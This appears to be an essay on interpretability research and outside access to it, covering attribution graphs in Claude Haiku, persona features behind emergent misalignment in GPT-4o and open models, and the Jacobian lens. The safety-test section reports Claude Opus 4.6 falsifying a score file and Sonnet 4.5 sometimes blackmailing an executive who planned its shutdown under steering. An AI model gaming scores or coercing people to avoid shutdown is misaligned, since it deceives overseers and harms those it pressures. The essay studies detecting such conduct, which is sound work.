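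Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The team prunes the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes but lowers the share of the behaviour it explains by only 20%. People then group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the Texas and capital groups together lead to a group that makes "Austin" the next word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, though they also found a shortcut alongside those steps.

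The graph describes the transcoder's version of Haiku, so the team then changed features in Haiku itself. Turning down the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Haiku then output other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento".

The graphs and these tests agree partly because the method guarantees that certain early features respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's answers, and I think that is right. An answer of "Sacramento" would be hard to explain if the Texas features had no role.

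### What a reader could alter in the graph

Anthropic published the graphs in an interface like the one its researchers use. Readers can click through the features, see the texts that activate them, follow a path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and regroup or relabel the features. This is useful because Anthropic calls its short labels very rough. A reader might notice, for example, that a feature in the Texas group responds mostly to cattle or oil.

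The reader cannot replace "Dallas" with "Fort Worth" and get a new graph, or turn down the Texas group and see what Haiku writes. The published edges allow some predictions about such changes, as in the invented example, but testing them requires making the changes in Haiku. Pruning also removes small edges, so the remaining edges may not add up to a feature's full input. The graph cannot show why the model moved information between tokens, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

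The poetry example shows why new prompts matter. Given a first line about a man who grabbed a carrot, Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and changing them there changed the final word. Anthropic found planned words like these in about half of the poems it studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. Testing more poems and training a second transcoder would help settle this, but only Anthropic could do either for Haiku.

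The team discloses that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that the paper's examples are successes from that quarter. This is more informative than the Sonnet paper, which gave no success rate for steering, but the team itself judged which results were "satisfying", and readers could not see the failures.

### Anthropic's tools for tracing open models

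To help others replicate the method, Anthropic published advice on building transcoders, details of the pruning and the code for the graph interface. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for open models, with a web version on Neuronpedia.

Here, unlike with the Haiku graphs, users can enter their own prompt, generate its graph, change a feature's value and see how the model's answer changes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers, wrote the library with help from members of the Haiku team. They used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so an outsider could run a test much like the Dallas one on a model small enough for a home computer.

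The first version reproduced only part of the Haiku method. Its Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and support for cross-layer transcoders came only in version 0.2.0. At that time, Neuronpedia also listed open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. Google DeepMind has since made many more dictionaries and transcoders openly available. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and others that span several layers.

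These releases make the method much easier to check, but they provide little evidence about whether Haiku plans its rhymes, because another model may solve the same task differently.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's next large study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), shows a dictionary being useful inside a lab. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

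To find out what had changed, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. This was smaller than its 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, but the training texts could be 1,024 tokens long instead of 64. The search had three steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and pick the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
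2. Steer the original model with each of these features, at a strength that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less, and see which ones make it misbehave.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, and see whether they behave better.

OpenAI's team kept ten features. Several responded to sarcasm, but the strongest, number 10, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the toxic persona feature. Its change in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main comparison. The feature could also give an early warning, because it was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

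Wang and colleagues report that the dictionary helped them make progress faster than simpler methods. They also admit that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had prompts that produced it. The result still favours dictionaries more than most of the tests on open models do. Unlike the GPT-4 viewer, it also shows what features do when someone uses them.

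In other ways, readers got less than in 2024. The GPT-4 viewer had 65,536 features, while this paper concentrates on ten. The examples now include chat conversations as well as web text, which is an improvement, but they show only the strongest activations. The features are numbered by how much their activation rose, so feature 10 is the one with the tenth-largest rise, and readers can't tell from the numbers where the features are in the dictionary.

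This became a problem in the next study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features in a new way, so their numbers do not match the earlier ones. Their method estimates how much a feature contributed to an answer without having to remove each feature in turn:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's internal vector at one token, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's decoder direction. The gradient g describes how the loss on the answer changes as a changes. If a extends 1.5 units further than average along d, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ is 0.3. The loss would therefore rise by about 0.3 if the component of a along d returned to its average.

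The team compared good and bad answers to the same prompts. One set of answers came from a model trained on bad health advice, and the other from a model that sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't. The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first both times. It fired on heated political writing, and turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. Readers can't tell from the published pages whether it was one of the ten features in the June paper, but anyone with the two decoder directions could check in seconds.

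OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examines features that protect against misalignment. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour could do little to cause bad behaviour, while the misaligned persona features could do both. OpenAI again described the features through examples and the tokens closest to their directions.

### Looking for the same persona in open models

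OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggested that other researchers test its finding on open-weight models from Turner and colleagues, who had reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller systems.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had already started similar work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained dictionaries with 131,072 features, found features for villains, cruelty and manipulation, and published the dictionaries. Setting ten of these features to zero made the misaligned models behave much better, though not perfectly.

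The suspicious features in Llama also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though less so than after bad advice, which is a reason to be more cautious about using them as an early warning. Perhaps chat training suppresses these features and any further training partly reverses this. In OpenAI's main comparison, the toxic persona feature separated good training data from bad without a mistake, so GPT-4o may behave differently, or OpenAI may have picked a better feature. Outsiders can measure how often harmless training data triggers the warning in Llama, but not in GPT-4o.

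The text used to train a dictionary may also affect which features it finds. In Llama, dictionaries trained only on general text found far fewer features related to misalignment than those trained on chat. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o dictionary only on general pretraining text, so the dictionary could have missed some important features.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the evidence to four open-weight models, which gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after bad fine-tuning. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. The close match with GPT-4o makes OpenAI's general explanation more believable, but does not confirm how well the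 toxic persona feature works.

### Words that Claude might say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which does not need a trained dictionary. The lens turns a vector from the middle of a model into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

For each layer ℓ, the team calculates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. It averages the answer over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and then applies

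lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where h is the vector, norm rescales it, W_U is the model's own table for turning final vectors into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same things. Suppose a model of width 2 has the vector (2, 0.1) in a middle layer, and its later layers swap the two entries. If the score for "spider" is the first entry of the final vector and the score for "ant" is the second, the logit lens would rank "spider" first. The Jacobian lens applies the swap and correctly ranks "ant" first.

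Each direction comes with a word, so nobody has to guess a label from examples. But the lens works only for single-token concepts, apart from some extensions for longer phrases. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues show that changing these directions changes the model's reasoning. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude normally answers 8. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory is how the brain shares information that a person is conscious of. When they removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude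 still wrote fluently but scored close to zero on multi-step reasoning.

Readers can browse the word lists for some Sonnet 4.5 prompts by layer and token in an interactive viewer, but cannot enter their own prompts. Publishing the matrices would also reveal the model's width, D, because each matrix is D × D.

The open substitute was available almost immediately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Four days later, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed 12 models for which the lens was available, including Gemma, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The lens may be the easiest method described here to apply to a new model, since it requires only the model and a modest collection of prompts.

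### Readings from Claude's safety tests

Anthropic also uses internal readings to judge whether a model is safe. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, for example, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens listed "realistic" while the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

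Another test used a story in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Sonnet never did so, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet was still reading the story. When the team suppressed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet sometimes blackmailed the executive. This finding makes Anthropic's own model look worse, and an outsider who saw only Sonnet's answers would probably have missed it.

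The false-score example is harder to judge because people also speak of manipulating data, so the word "manipulation" might appear when Claude edits a spreadsheet honestly. The published example doesn't include the word's precision or recall as a sign of fabrication. An obvious check on the blackmail test is to suppress an equal number of unrelated directions and see whether the threats still appear.

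### Access for people instead of files

Anthropic let two outside neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, Dehaene and Naccache, influence the 2026 study before it came out. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, in May and June. Anthropic's report was still changing at the time, partly because of their questions, and the commentary italicizes the passages about findings that came after their first draft.

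Anthropic published this and other responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also asked for a public review, which appeared on LessWrong as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. OpenAI had also sought outside opinions, and its persona paper thanks Lindsey and Trenton Bricken, who both worked on Anthropic's Haiku study, for feedback.

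Consulting experts during a study is more useful than having them comment on a finished page, because they can ask for a missing comparison while the researchers still have time to run it. But the company chooses the experts, and if its staff run the experiments, the experts have to trust the results just as other readers do.

Direct access would be a bigger step. Wang and colleagues mention an auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues in which teams had to find a model's hidden problem. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to find it and trace it to the training data, which they could not have done from feature pages alone.

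In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How well this can replace a public dictionary depends on whether the evaluators may use the companies' internal tools or only talk to the models.

| | Public download | Invited comment | Embedded evaluator with internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test? | Anyone with enough computing power | The company's staff, at the expert's suggestion | People the company admits |
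| What can they publish? | Anything the licence allows | Their opinion of the results they receive | Whatever their agreement allows |
| Who can repeat the test? | Anyone with a copy | The company | The company, or another evaluator it admits |

Access to the model is the one advantage an evaluator of a closed model has over someone with a downloaded dictionary. The evaluator could measure how often the deception feature misses replies in which Claude misleads a user, and publish the result without revealing any weights or the model's width.

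The details of the agreement would matter a lot. If the company could veto the report, readers might see only the good results. If the evaluator had to choose from a list of approved features, the test might leave out the worst ones. The company would also have to keep the old model and dictionary, at least in storage, so that a second evaluator could repeat the test a year later.
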